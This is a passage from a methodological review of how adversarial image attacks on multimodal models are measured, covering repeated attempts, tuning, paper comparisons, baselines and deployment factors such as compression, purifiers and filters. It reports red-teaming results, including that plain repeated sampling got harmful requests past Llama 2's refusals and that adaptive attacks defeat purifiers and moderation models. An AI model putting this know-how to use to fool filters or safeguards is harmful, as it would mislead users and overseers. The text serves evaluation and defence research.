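The split of ImageNet classes into two groups matters for training SPARK. PRAF-Attack has no such training, so its three-point drop between the two groups reflects only a different draw of classes and images. The drop from the first group to ObjectNet is 19 points on both averages, far outside any confidence interval calculated from the ImageNet results.

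Chance matches were probably more common on ObjectNet, so they can't explain the drop. AnyAttack, which almost never succeeded in this test, had an average similarity score of 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.11 on ObjectNet. The victim models may describe ObjectNet's targets less consistently, which would make matches harder to get, or the attack may work less well on ObjectNet.

Changing the image collection can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the first ImageNet set, SPARK alone succeeded 53.4% of the time and MPCAttack 48.5%. On ObjectNet, SPARK succeeded 19.9% of the time and MPCAttack 31.6%. SPARK was trained on ImageNet images to produce perturbations, while MPCAttack computes each one from scratch, so a change of collection was more likely to lower SPARK's success rate. A tester who has two or three collections should report the results for each separately and include at least one collection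 that resembles the images the real service receives.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If K attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 5%, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty will succeed 92% of the time. So an attack can have a much higher success rate just because the tester allowed more attempts.

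Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two text jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The newer method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89%, and the older one, GCG, had 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG sampled only one. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time.

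Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, drawing 49 responses under each setting, to see how much the settings contributed. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest randomness. The best-of-49 rate rose with randomness because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the apparent advantage of certain settings therefore came from the repeated tries.

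They also tested plain repetition as an attack. With no jailbreak, 83% of harmful requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other 16 jailbreaks were below 60%. A new attack's best-of-K success rate should have to beat the rate from K tries of a trivial attack.

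For image attacks, a new attempt could be:

- another random start for the perturbation;
- another source or target image;
- another crop or size of the same adversarial image;
- another wording of the question;
- another answer to the same image and question.

These attempts are rarely independent, so a tester can't put the average success rate into the formula. Suppose the average is 20%. Ten tries would succeed at least once on about 89% of images if every image had an independent 20% chance at each try, but on only 20% if a fifth of the images always succeeded and the rest never did.

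The deepfake experiment by Mamede and colleagues lies between these extremes. Under CW-EOT, an image made with one surrogate fooled another detector 19.5% of the time. If 59 tries at that rate were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed for every picture, but in the experiment this happened for only 90.0% of pictures. Testers should therefore measure the best-of-K rate directly and report it with the single-try rate.

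The threat model determines whether to use the success rate for a single try or the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds. A seller who posts ten altered photos of one product may need only one to fool a shopping assistant, so the chance of at least one success matters. If the attacker can post only one photo, the single-try rate matters.

### Tuning the attack on the victim

Researchers who tune an attack's settings on a victim model also make uncounted attempts, as Jia and colleagues did with six commercial models.

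Li and colleagues used a different step size for Claude 3.5 than for the other victims. The step size is how far the attack may move each pixel at each step, in units of 1/255. The appendix tests five values on 100 images, with these keyword matching rates at the 0.25 threshold:

| Step size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matches on Claude 3.5 | 14% | 21% | 31% | 24% | 21% |

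According to the appendix, the main experiments use a step size of 0.75 because it "provides generally better results on Claude-3.5". The main text applies this value only to Claude 3.5, while the appendix can be read as applying it to every victim model. The main results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 match the appendix's results for a step size of 1, which supports the main text's version.

The main result for Claude 3.5 is also 31%, so the paper appears to report the same run that made 0.75 look best. This favours lucky results. If five settings each had a true rate of 24% and their results were independent, the best of the five would average about 29% on 100 images. Using the same images for all five reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

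The change in step size probably had little practical effect here. The success rate on Claude 3.5, as scored by the language-model judge, was 26% with a step size of 1 and 29% with 0.75. When Li and colleagues extended the test from 100 to 1,000 images, the rate on Claude 3.5 fell to 19.4%. GPT-4o's rate also fell, from 95% to 86.8%, although it had no special setting, so the first 100 images were probably easier.

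Nie and colleagues compare settings for O-Attack on six of the commercial models in their main results. When they varied how much randomness the attack adds to its surrogates, their chosen schedule averaged 81.4%, while three alternatives averaged between 72.7% and 75.8%.

The main test includes four other commercial models that do not appear in these comparisons, so readers can check how much tuning might have helped. O-Attack averaged 70.6% on those four, nearly 11 points lower than on the models in the comparisons. But its rivals also did worse on these four, and O-Attack's lead over the strongest rival shrank only from 11.7 to 10.4 points, which is decent evidence that tuning explains little of the lead.

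A cleaner design first sets aside some images and some victim models. The researchers choose every setting using the rest, then run the final attack once on the held-out images and models. If a setting differs between victim models, the paper should also report the result when all of them share one setting.

### How few victims a test usually has

Many papers test a handful of victims, and several of these are often versions of one product. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on eight commercial models, with these results on 100 images:

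| Developer | Victims | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 | 95%, 95%, 94% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version | 78%, 81% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and its reasoning version | 29%, 37%, 35% |

The rates differ by at most eight points between models from the same developer and by at least 13 between models from different developers. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart have similar vision components. These eight victim models provide little more evidence of how well the attack works on commercial models in general than three would. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from three models by one developer.

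Nie and colleagues tested 24 victim models. O-Attack's success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6, and M-Attack's ranged from 12.6% to 73.9% on the same two models. A paper that tested only one victim could have reported almost any rate within these ranges.

O-Attack's average over the 24 models was 79.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If six victims were a random sample from a population with that spread, the 95% margin around their average would be about ±12 points, and with three victims it would be about ±28. The margin from sampling 1,000 images on one victim is at most ±3.1 points. Researchers choose victims that are popular or easy to access rather than sampling them at random, and including related versions of a model further reduces the effective number of victims.

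A single victim model is enough if the tester only wants to know about one named model. The report should then name the version and make no claim about others.

The surrogates are a small sample as well. Katzir and Elovici trained two surrogates with the same architecture and data but different random starting values. They used each surrogate to attack the same 100 pictures with the same settings, then tested the resulting images on 100 victims. The two surrogates' images had the same outcome in 82% of targeted cases and 80% of untargeted ones, but in many of these cases both images failed. After they excluded adversarial images that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 14% for targeted attacks and 27% for untargeted ones.

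These numbers are for individual images, so the two surrogates' average success rates could still be close. A sensible test for someone who trains their own surrogates is to repeat the experiment with several random starts and report the spread.

With public CLIP encoders, the tester can instead leave out one surrogate at a time. A single missing encoder can make a victim look almost immune. When Li and colleagues removed ViT-B/32 from M-Attack's three surrogates, the success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. When they removed LAION's ViT-g/14 instead, it was 17% on Claude 3.5 and 66% on GPT-4o.

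### Planning the sample size

Before running a test, the tester should decide on the smallest difference worth detecting. The 14-point threshold for two sets of 100 images is not that number. If the true difference is exactly 14 points, the observed one will fall below the threshold about half the time. Testers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and *evalci* includes a calculator for this. Near a success rate of 50%, the detectable difference is approximately

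2.8 × √( 0.5 / n ) for separate sets of n images

2.8 × √( d / n ) for the same n images

where d is the share of images on which exactly one of the two attacks succeeds. In SPARK's tests, the published intervals imply values of d between about 19% and 29%. The table assumes 25%. Two very different attacks may have a higher d, so a small pilot test is the best way to estimate it.

| Images | Margin on one rate near 50% | Detectable difference, separate sets | Detectable difference, same images | Upper limit after no successes |
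|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 20 points | 14 points | 3.7% |
| 300 | ±5.6 points | 11 points | 8 points | 1.3% |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 9 points | 6 points | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6 points | 4.4 points | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | 3.6 points | 2.6 points | 0.1% |

The first column gives the number of independent images, not answers. A tester who plans ten comparisons instead of one needs about 70% more images to keep the same chance of detecting each difference after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

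Running both attacks on the same 1,000 images is enough to detect most differences that would matter in practice for a claim about one named model. To support a claim about multimodal models in general, it is better to use extra queries on victim models from other developers than on more images, because going from 1,000 to 3,000 images narrows the margin of error for each victim by little more than one percentage point.

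## Comparing success rates between papers

Three papers report M-Attack success rates of 95% and 73% on GPT-4o and 29.1% on GPT-5.4. Other results in these papers show that the two GPT-4o rates differ because of the thresholds and images used, so that gap is not evidence of a mistake or of a partial fix by OpenAI.

### How to line up two results

1. List the settings behind each result: the exact version of the victim, surrogates, budget, steps, source and target images, captioning prompt, judge, threshold, number of images, and attempts per image.
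2. Cross out the settings that match.
3. For each remaining setting, look for a bridging result, meaning a pair of measurements that differ only in that setting. It shows roughly how much the setting matters.
4. Check whether both papers ran a second attack on similar victims. A stricter judge or harder images should lower the rates of both attacks.
5. Attribute the gap to a setting only if a bridging result supports this. Otherwise, list the possible explanations and leave the question open.

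Settings with the same name may differ. Many papers use GPTScore, but this scoring method works with different judge models, and Shahgir and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B. The names of victim models can also be vague. In the O-Attack paper by Nie and colleagues, the reference for "Gemini 3.1" leads to the documentation for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same paper lists Grok 4.3 in its main results but Grok 4.1 in its question-answering results.

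### M-Attack on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5

The 73% comes from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FOA-Attack. They re-ran M-Attack, an older attack, as a baseline to compare with FOA-Attack. They used the same three CLIP surrogates as Li and colleagues, the same budget of 16/255, 300 steps, source images from the same competition, and the same instructions for the judge.

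The threshold was different. Li and colleagues required a similarity score above 0.3, while Jia, Gao and colleagues required more than 0.5 and say so in a footnote. The 73% also comes from a side experiment on 100 randomly selected images, not from their main test on 1,000. Both papers report enough results to connect the two rates one change at a time:

| Result | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
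| Li and colleagues, 100 images, threshold 0.3 | 95% | 29% |
| Same paper, 1,000 images | 86.8% | 19.4% |
| Same paper, 1,000 images, threshold 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.5% |
| Jia, Gao and colleagues, 1,000 images, threshold 0.5 | 60.3% | 6.0% |
| Same paper, 100 images, threshold 0.5 | 73% | 10% |

Raising the threshold lowered the rate on GPT-4o by 25 points. Switching research groups changed it by only about one point. Both sets of 100 images gave higher rates than the full 1,000, which partly hides the effect of the threshold. Taking the changes in another order would somewhat alter the size of each effect.

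The success rate against Claude 3.5 is ten points lower on 1,000 images than on 100. About three of those points may come from the special step size that Li and colleagues used only in the 100-image test.

The captioning prompts are harder to compare, because Li and colleagues print only the prompts for the keyword matcher and the judge. Jia, Gao and colleagues asked the victim model to "Describe this image". Any difference between the captioning prompts probably had little effect, since the two groups have three commercial victim models and five thresholds in common, and their M-Attack rates on 1,000 images never differ by more than 1.8 points.

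### M-Attack on newer models

Nie and colleagues re-ran M-Attack on 1,000 pairs with its original code, the same three surrogates, 300 steps, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. The fair comparison is therefore with the 1,000-image results at that threshold, not with the 95% and 29% figures. M-Attack's success rate was about 60% on GPT-4o, 29.1% on GPT-5.4, about 6% on Claude 3.5 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6.

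A stricter judge or harder target images could explain why the success rate fell on OpenAI's models, but either should also have lowered the rate on Anthropic's models. That rate rose instead, which suggests that the victim models themselves differ. The paper that introduced PRAF-Attack also compares two OpenAI models under the same protocol, reporting success rates for M-Attack of 68.1% on GPT-4o and 23.0% on GPT-5.4.

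None of these papers tested M-Attack on both Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.6. But changing the judge moved PRAF-Attack's average rates by 10 to 15 points, much less than the rise of about 37 points here, so the change of victim model is still the most likely cause. The FOA-Attack paper measured a success rate of only 8.9% on Claude 3.7, which suggests that most of the rise came after that version.

These results do not show what changed inside the models. A new vision encoder, a different way of resizing images or a different captioning style could each affect the success rate. The lower rate on GPT-5.4 is therefore not evidence that OpenAI added a defense against such attacks.

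### AnyAttack's disappearing success

AnyAttack is a trained network that produces a perturbation in a single pass, without optimising it separately for each image. Its success rate ranges from 0.4% to 42% in the tests in the table below. The last column gives M-Attack's rate in the same test, except in the last row, where it gives the rate for its successor, M-Attack-v2. The test in the top row used 100 pairs, and the others used 1,000.

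| Test | Victim | Threshold | AnyAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.3 | 42% | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 29.1% |
| Jia, Gao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.5 | 38.4% | 67.1% |
| Nie and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.5 | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Six open models | 0.5 | 0.4% | 50.5% (v2) |

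Most of the fall from 42% to 2.3% comes from the change in threshold. On 1,000 images, AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o was 41.9% at a threshold of 0.3, almost the same as on 100 images. The remaining drop, from 8.2% to 2.3%, could come from the change of victim model, since M-Attack's rate also fell by more than half.

The LLaVA-1.6 results can't be explained this way. Both papers use the same threshold and a victim model with the same name, yet AnyAttack's rate is 38.4% in one and 3.3% in the other. A stricter judge or harder images probably don't explain the drop, because M-Attack did slightly better in the test where AnyAttack scored 3.3%. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern. AnyAttack scored 10.2% and 8.3% on two sizes of the model in the FOA-Attack paper but 0.3% in the O-Attack paper, while M-Attack scored between 21% and 27% in all three cases.

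The most likely explanation is that the groups ran AnyAttack differently. Li and colleagues describe it as a network that is pre-trained at large scale and then fine-tuned on a particular dataset. A group that skipped the fine-tuning, or fine-tuned the network for other images, would be using it outside its intended setting. Loading the wrong checkpoint or scaling the perturbation incorrectly could have the same effect.

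Shahgir and colleagues also mention as a limitation that AnyAttack, unlike SPARK, doesn't take the source image as an input. SPARK also had the advantage of training on ImageNet, the source of two of their three test sets. SPARK alone still succeeded far more often than AnyAttack on ObjectNet, where familiar classes can't explain its lead. AnyAttack's success rate there was only 1.2%.

Before testing AnyAttack on new victim models, the tester should check for a broken baseline by reproducing one of the paper's results with its checkpoint and images. The tester should also confirm that the perturbation brings the image's embedding closer to the target's on AnyAttack's own surrogates. If it doesn't, the 0.4% reflects a problem with the setup rather than the strength of the attack.

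Two papers can report matching results without having measured them independently. The FOA-Attack and M-Attack papers report identical success rates for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Separate runs would almost never agree on all twelve rates, so they probably come from the same data.

### How comparisons put baselines at a disadvantage

Researchers who introduce an attack know how to get the best results from it and have less reason to spend weeks improving the baselines. This can unintentionally make the baselines look weaker than they are.

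**Surrogates.** Li and colleagues gave M-Attack three surrogates, but ran AttackVLM, an older attack, with one at a time because it is a single-model method. They found a success rate of 2% on GPT-4o with each of the three. Jia, Gao and colleagues got very different results for AttackVLM with the same surrogates, budget and 0.3 threshold:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM with ViT-B/32 | 20.1% | 14.8% |
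| AttackVLM with ViT-B/16 | 40.8% | 2.4% |
| AttackVLM with LAION's ViT-g/14 | 69.9% | 3.5% |
| M-Attack with all three | 86.8% | 17.9% |

The best single surrogate for one victim was a poor choice for the other. M-Attack's lead on GPT-4o would be 67 points in a paper that used only ViT-B/32, but it is 17 points with the best single surrogate.

This doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found only 2% with ViT-g/14. Step size isn't the reason, because they tried five values for AttackVLM with its default surrogate and its success rate never exceeded 3% on GPT-4o. The two groups may have used different code. If Jia, Gao and colleagues ran AttackVLM inside M-Attack's code and kept its random cropping, their baseline was effectively M-Attack with one surrogate. Li and colleagues found that most attacks failed without cropping, so keeping it could account for a very large gap.

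**Copied results.** The FOA-Attack paper also compares keyword matching rates, and all nine of its rates for M-Attack are identical to those in Li and colleagues' earlier paper. For AttackVLM with ViT-g/14, it reports a keyword match on GPT-4o for 7% of images, although the judge accepted 39.7% of the captions in its main test. The keyword rates for the older attacks therefore probably come from the earlier paper. Copying preserves a baseline's original settings, but the new attack may be tested on different images or a later version of the victim model, so a paper should mark every copied rate.

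**Extra attempts.** FOA-Attack groups local image features into three clusters and, if the attack fails, tries again with five. On 100 images, this second try accounts for most of its lead over M-Attack:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% | 90 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, one try | 76% | 12% | 113 minutes |
| FOA-Attack, up to two tries | 81% | 16% | 217 minutes |

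A fairer test would give M-Attack a second random start on the images where it failed. If "fails" means failing on the victim model, FOA-Attack also uses feedback that a strict transfer attacker wouldn't have.

More computation can shrink a new attack's lead. With 300 steps, SPARK's starting perturbation raised PRAF-Attack's average success rate from 61.6% to 69.0%. With 600 steps, it raised the rate from 66.8% to 70.2%, so the gain fell from 7.4 points to 3.4.

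O-Attack averaged 81.4% on six commercial models and took about 245 seconds per image, while MPCAttack averaged 69.7% and took about 79 seconds. A faster version of O-Attack averaged 71.7% and took 86 seconds. At similar running times, O-Attack's lead was 2 points instead of nearly 12. The faster version's rates are all whole percentages, which again suggests a test on only 100 pairs, so this small lead could easily be chance. However, O-Attack used fewer surrogates than MPCAttack.

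Nie and colleagues used the original implementations of all the baselines. This avoids errors in rewriting them, but the code's default settings may suit the victim models available when it was released. If researchers tune a new attack on current victim models, they should tune each baseline a similar amount.

### What a fair comparison can establish

Shahgir and colleagues ran M-Attack-v2, MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack with the same three surrogates, so differences in surrogates can't explain the ranking of their success rates. On six open models, PRAF-Attack averaged 61.6%, M-Attack-v2 50.5% and MPCAttack 48.5%.

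But a shared set of surrogates can favour some attacks. M-Attack-v2 normally uses four surrogates and MPCAttack five, so both had fewer than their developers intended. Even with the shared set, M-Attack-v2 needed about 24 times as much computation per image as PRAF-Attack. A shared set shows which method makes the best use of those encoders, but finding the strongest attack available also requires running each method with its own best set.

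A ranking is usually easier to reproduce than a rate, as M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also show. On Qwen3-VL, their rates were 86.1% and 80.0%, respectively, in the O-Attack paper, but 56.9% and 55.5% in the SPARK paper. The surrogates, images and judge all changed, and no bridging result separates their effects. M-Attack-v2 ranked higher in both papers on this model, but the order isn't stable in general. Nie and colleagues found M-Attack-v2 0.9 points ahead on average across ten commercial models and MPCAttack 1.9 points ahead across 14 others.

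Rankings are more convincing when they come from researchers who developed neither attack. In Nie and colleagues' test, FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by an average of 7.8 points on the ten commercial models and 4.9 points on the other 14. M-Attack led on only three of the 24 models, and narrowly. This supports the original claim that FOA-Attack is stronger, although Nie and colleagues ran a slow version of FOA-Attack with up to ten clusters.

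*On Success and Simplicity*, from July 2026, examines whether newer attacks need all their added parts. It studies attacks that alter a caption, then its image, then the caption again. The proposed replacement, SimVLA, drops the last stage and ignores caption words that have little to do with the image. On image-text retrieval with Flickr30K, SimVLA's transfer results were 8.0% to 14.7% better than those of the strongest earlier attack, and it took about 36% as long.

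This is good evidence that a more complicated attack isn't necessarily stronger, but it isn't a neutral re-evaluation, because the researchers were promoting their own attack. They also used a newer optimiser for the image stage, which is not part of the simplification. They measured the optimiser's contribution separately, and those measurements are a better guide to the value of the simpler design than the headline gain.

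### A reporting table

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by filling in one table for each attack they compare, including the baselines. The example uses M-Attack as Jia, Gao and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o.

| Setting | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Exact version and dates of the queries | GPT-4o, with its version identifier and dates |
| Source of the result | New run, published images or copied rate | New run |
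| Surrogates | Every model and its weights | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, LAION's ViT-g/14 |
| Perturbation | Budget, step size and number of steps | 16/255, 1/255, 300 steps |
| Tuning | Settings tried, and on which victims | None; settings from the M-Attack paper |
| Images | Source and target collections, and how they were paired | 1,000 competition images; 1,000 random MSCOCO images |
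| Captioning prompt | Full wording | "Describe this image" |
| Judge | Model, version and full instructions | GPTScore, with the judging model's name and the instructions from the M-Attack paper |
| Success criterion | Threshold, and whether a score equal to it counts | Above 0.5 |
| Attempts | Tries per image, and any feedback between them | One, no feedback |
| Cost | Computing time per image, plus any training | About 54 seconds on one A100 processor |
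| Reproduction check | Published rate and the new rate under the same settings | 61.4% published, 60.3% in the new run |
| Result | Success rate and confidence interval | 60.3% (57.2% to 63.3%) |

For attacks that use a trained generator, the computation entry should include training. SPARK needs less than 1% of PRAF-Attack's computation to alter one image, but training it took about as much computation as 230,000 PRAF-Attack runs with three surrogates.

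## From a transfer rate to the risk for a deployed system

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which researchers sent an altered image straight to a model and asked for a short caption. In a product, the image passes through other software first, and the answer may pass through more software, or a person, before it can do harm. A transfer rate is therefore the first of several numbers that a risk estimate needs.

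Shahgir and colleagues reported transfer rates for frontier models in November 2026. They ran PRAF-Attack with five surrogates and SPARK's starting perturbation, at a budget of 16/255. Qwen3.8-27B judged the captions, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as success. Each row covers 1,000 image pairs.

| Test images | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
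| ImageNet, other classes | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

The first row is the paper's headline result. As in the tests without SPARK, all three models have their lowest rates on ObjectNet.

### What a product adds

Suppose a shopping site has an assistant that answers questions about sellers' photos. The site shrinks and compresses each uploaded photo, then passes it to the assistant with the product title, other photos, the shopper's question and a system prompt containing the company's standing instructions. A filter may block suspicious images or answers, and an employee may check expensive listings. The supplier may also replace the model without telling anyone. Most of these steps make an attack less likely to work, but some can make it more likely.

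### Resizing and compression

Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can destroy a finely tuned pattern. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) studies images whose pixel patterns are meant to improve a model's accuracy on test tasks rather than fool it. Resizing these images lowered average accuracy by 22 to 24 points on Qwen3.5-0.8B, 21 to 29 on LFM2-VL-1.6B and 38 to 39 on Qwen2-VL-2B.

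JPEG compression did less damage on two of the three models. At quality 95, the loss was 5.2 and 4.2 points on the first two, but 34.0 on Qwen2-VL-2B. Nearly all of it came from how JPEG handles colour, which it separates from brightness and by default averages over blocks of two by two pixels. This averaging alone caused losses of 4.3, 4.5 and 33.9 points. Without it, compression was harmless at the quality levels tested, down to 50. A tester who wants to imitate a product's compression therefore has to copy its colour setting as well as its quality setting.

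Some transfer attacks survive such processing better than others. Yuan and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75, a light blur, or a crop enlarged back to the original size, then sent the images to three commercial models. Their FRA-Attack succeeded more often than M-Attack-v2 in every case. On Claude, its lead was 9.3 points after JPEG and 16.0 after cropping. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to FRA-Attack's smoother, broader patterns, which compression and blurring remove less easily. This is plausible, but the lead is evidence of better survival only if it is larger than the lead on unprocessed images. In *Mosaic* (2026), a jailbreak study, JPEG and blur both lowered success on three commercial models, with blur lowering it more.

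### Purifiers and attackers who expect them

Some developers add a purifier, a step that tries to remove adversarial patterns before the image reaches the model. It can be as simple as a blur, or it can use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then reconstructs a clean version.

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. They ran untargeted attacks on 500 images with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. The ordinary attack, PGD, did not account for the purifier. The adaptive attack computed its adversarial images through DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier that was not one of the eight.

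| Purifier | Errors on clean pictures | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
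| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

With ContrastDiff as the purifier, the ordinary attack caused errors on 5.0% of pictures, barely more than the 4.6% the purifier caused alone. The adaptive attack still succeeded on 58.0%. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4% for the adaptive attack, but this includes the row without a purifier. Across the eight purifiers, the adaptive attack averages about 79%, compared with about 16% for the ordinary attack.

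The attacker doesn't need to know which purifier the product uses, but the choice of surrogate purifier affects how often the attack succeeds. Images computed with a mean filter as the surrogate fooled the classifier every time when the same filter purified them, but only 7.4% of the time when DiffPure did.

The attacker had exact gradients for the classifier and only the purifier was unknown, so these are not transfer rates in the usual sense. A product owner can't tell from them how many images would get through. The experiment does show that testing with an ordinary attack can make a purifier look far safer than it is.

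A purifier can also stop a classifier from giving the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the right one. When Xu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an ImageNet classifier, their attack's targeted success rate fell from 79.1% to 18.7%, but accuracy on the same perturbed pictures rose only from 5.8% to 27.4%. Another purifier, TPAP, cut targeted success from 70.6% to 0.6%, but it also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 69.8% to 32.4%, a loss few companies would accept.

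### Other questions, more context and more reasoning

Someone who posts an altered photo can't control what people will ask about it. Nie and colleagues tested this situation with pictures from VQA v2, a collection of images with questions and human answers. They computed the adversarial images without using the questions, then asked six commercial models the questions. Average accuracy was 60.7% on clean images and 16.1% on images altered with O-Attack.

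The table compares this test with the captioning results at the same budget of 16/255. The models are the same, except that the captioning test lists a later version of Grok.

| Attack | Targeted success in captioning | Accuracy on questions | Relative drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.7% | – |
| M-Attack | 39.7% | 29.3% | 52% |
| FOA-Attack | 46.2% | 29.5% | 51% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 69.2% | 24.1% | 60% |
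| MPCAttack | 69.7% | 22.0% | 64% |
| O-Attack | 81.4% | 16.1% | 73% |

O-Attack's captioning rate is twice M-Attack's, but the drop in accuracy it causes is less than 1.5 times as large. For a product that only needs to interpret images correctly, M-Attack is therefore a more serious problem than its 39.7% captioning rate suggests.

Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.1 both scored only 45.2% on unaltered images, perhaps because the scoring compares answers with short human ones and gives no credit for correct answers that are worded differently. This low clean accuracy calls for some caution, and the drop from it is more informative than the 16.1% alone.

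More reasoning did not protect the models. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, and the average similarity score rose from 0.601 to 0.649. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify the error. But if the test used about 100 images, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a six-point rise could easily be chance. The evidence that reasoning doesn't protect much is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

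System prompts and extra context could make an adversarial image more or less likely to fool the model. A title such as "toy fire engine" may make the model less likely to answer that the photo shows geese, while an instruction to answer in one confident sentence may keep it from mentioning that the picture looks strange. The tester can measure the effect by sending the same adversarial images twice, once with a bare question and once with the product's real prompt, title and accompanying photos.

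### Tests on public services

The 22% success rate on the Bard chatbot comes from an early test of this kind, *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), by Dong, Chen and colleagues. Google has since replaced Bard, so the figure is only of historical interest.

Xu and colleagues tested four image search services, so their results reflect any resizing and compression the companies apply. They added their universal "hen" perturbation, at a budget of 16/255, to 100 ImageNet pictures and submitted each one by hand. The attack succeeded on 53% of the pictures on Google, 68% on Taobao, 79% on JD and 84% on Baidu.

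The definition of success was generous and included results that showed hen-like objects or members of similar classes. The share of results in the hen category itself was still above 40% on every service. Chance matches explain little of this, because the weakest of four earlier attacks scored only 6% on Google and 9% on Baidu under the generous definition.

Xu and colleagues also sorted the answers of three chatbots to the same kind of picture.

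| Answer | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen described as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

They count the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. The rate on GPT-4o is 16% for an attacker who needs the original object to disappear from the answer.

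Commercial labelling services return a list of labels for each picture. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) studied transfer to such services on a large scale, including those of Amazon and Google. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested four Chinese services. The table shows the four services' accuracy on clean pictures and under three of the older attacks in the comparison.

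| Pictures | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.3% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 44.8% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| RAP | 22.6% | 20.6% | 18.8% | 47.2% | 27.3% |
| GRA | 25.3% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |

Tencent's service was wrong on 82.5% of pictures under GRA, but it was wrong on 53.0% even without an attack. The best attack depends on the service. MI-FGSM is the least effective of the three on average but by far the most effective on Huawei's. An attacker who used the best of the three on each service would bring average accuracy down to 19.9%, lower than any single attack would.

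*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures to test Baidu's cloud service, which recognises over 100,000 categories. Its attack beat the others by at least five percentage points, but five points is only three pictures, so the test is weak evidence of which attack is strongest.

Qian (2026), in *JECA²*, measured a much larger gap between attack success in the laboratory and on commercial models. The attack makes a model that detects manipulated photographs classify a fake as real. With full access to the model and a budget of 8/255, it succeeded 80.3% of the time when it changed only the image, and 87.2% when it also altered the model's internal representation of the prompt. When transferred to three older commercial models, the attack succeeded 14.6% of the time on GPT-4V, 11.9% on Claude 3 Opus and 18.2% on Gemini Pro, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. All three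 transfer rates are less than a quarter of the 80.3% for the image-only attack. These low rates are credible because Qian counted only fakes that the model had recognised before the attack.

### Filters, reviewers and model updates

A filter could use remarks like GPT-4o's about an unnatural layer as a warning sign, but it would miss the images that drew no such remark, which matter most. A filter that is itself a multimodal model can also be fooled, as Nie and colleagues' moderation test showed.

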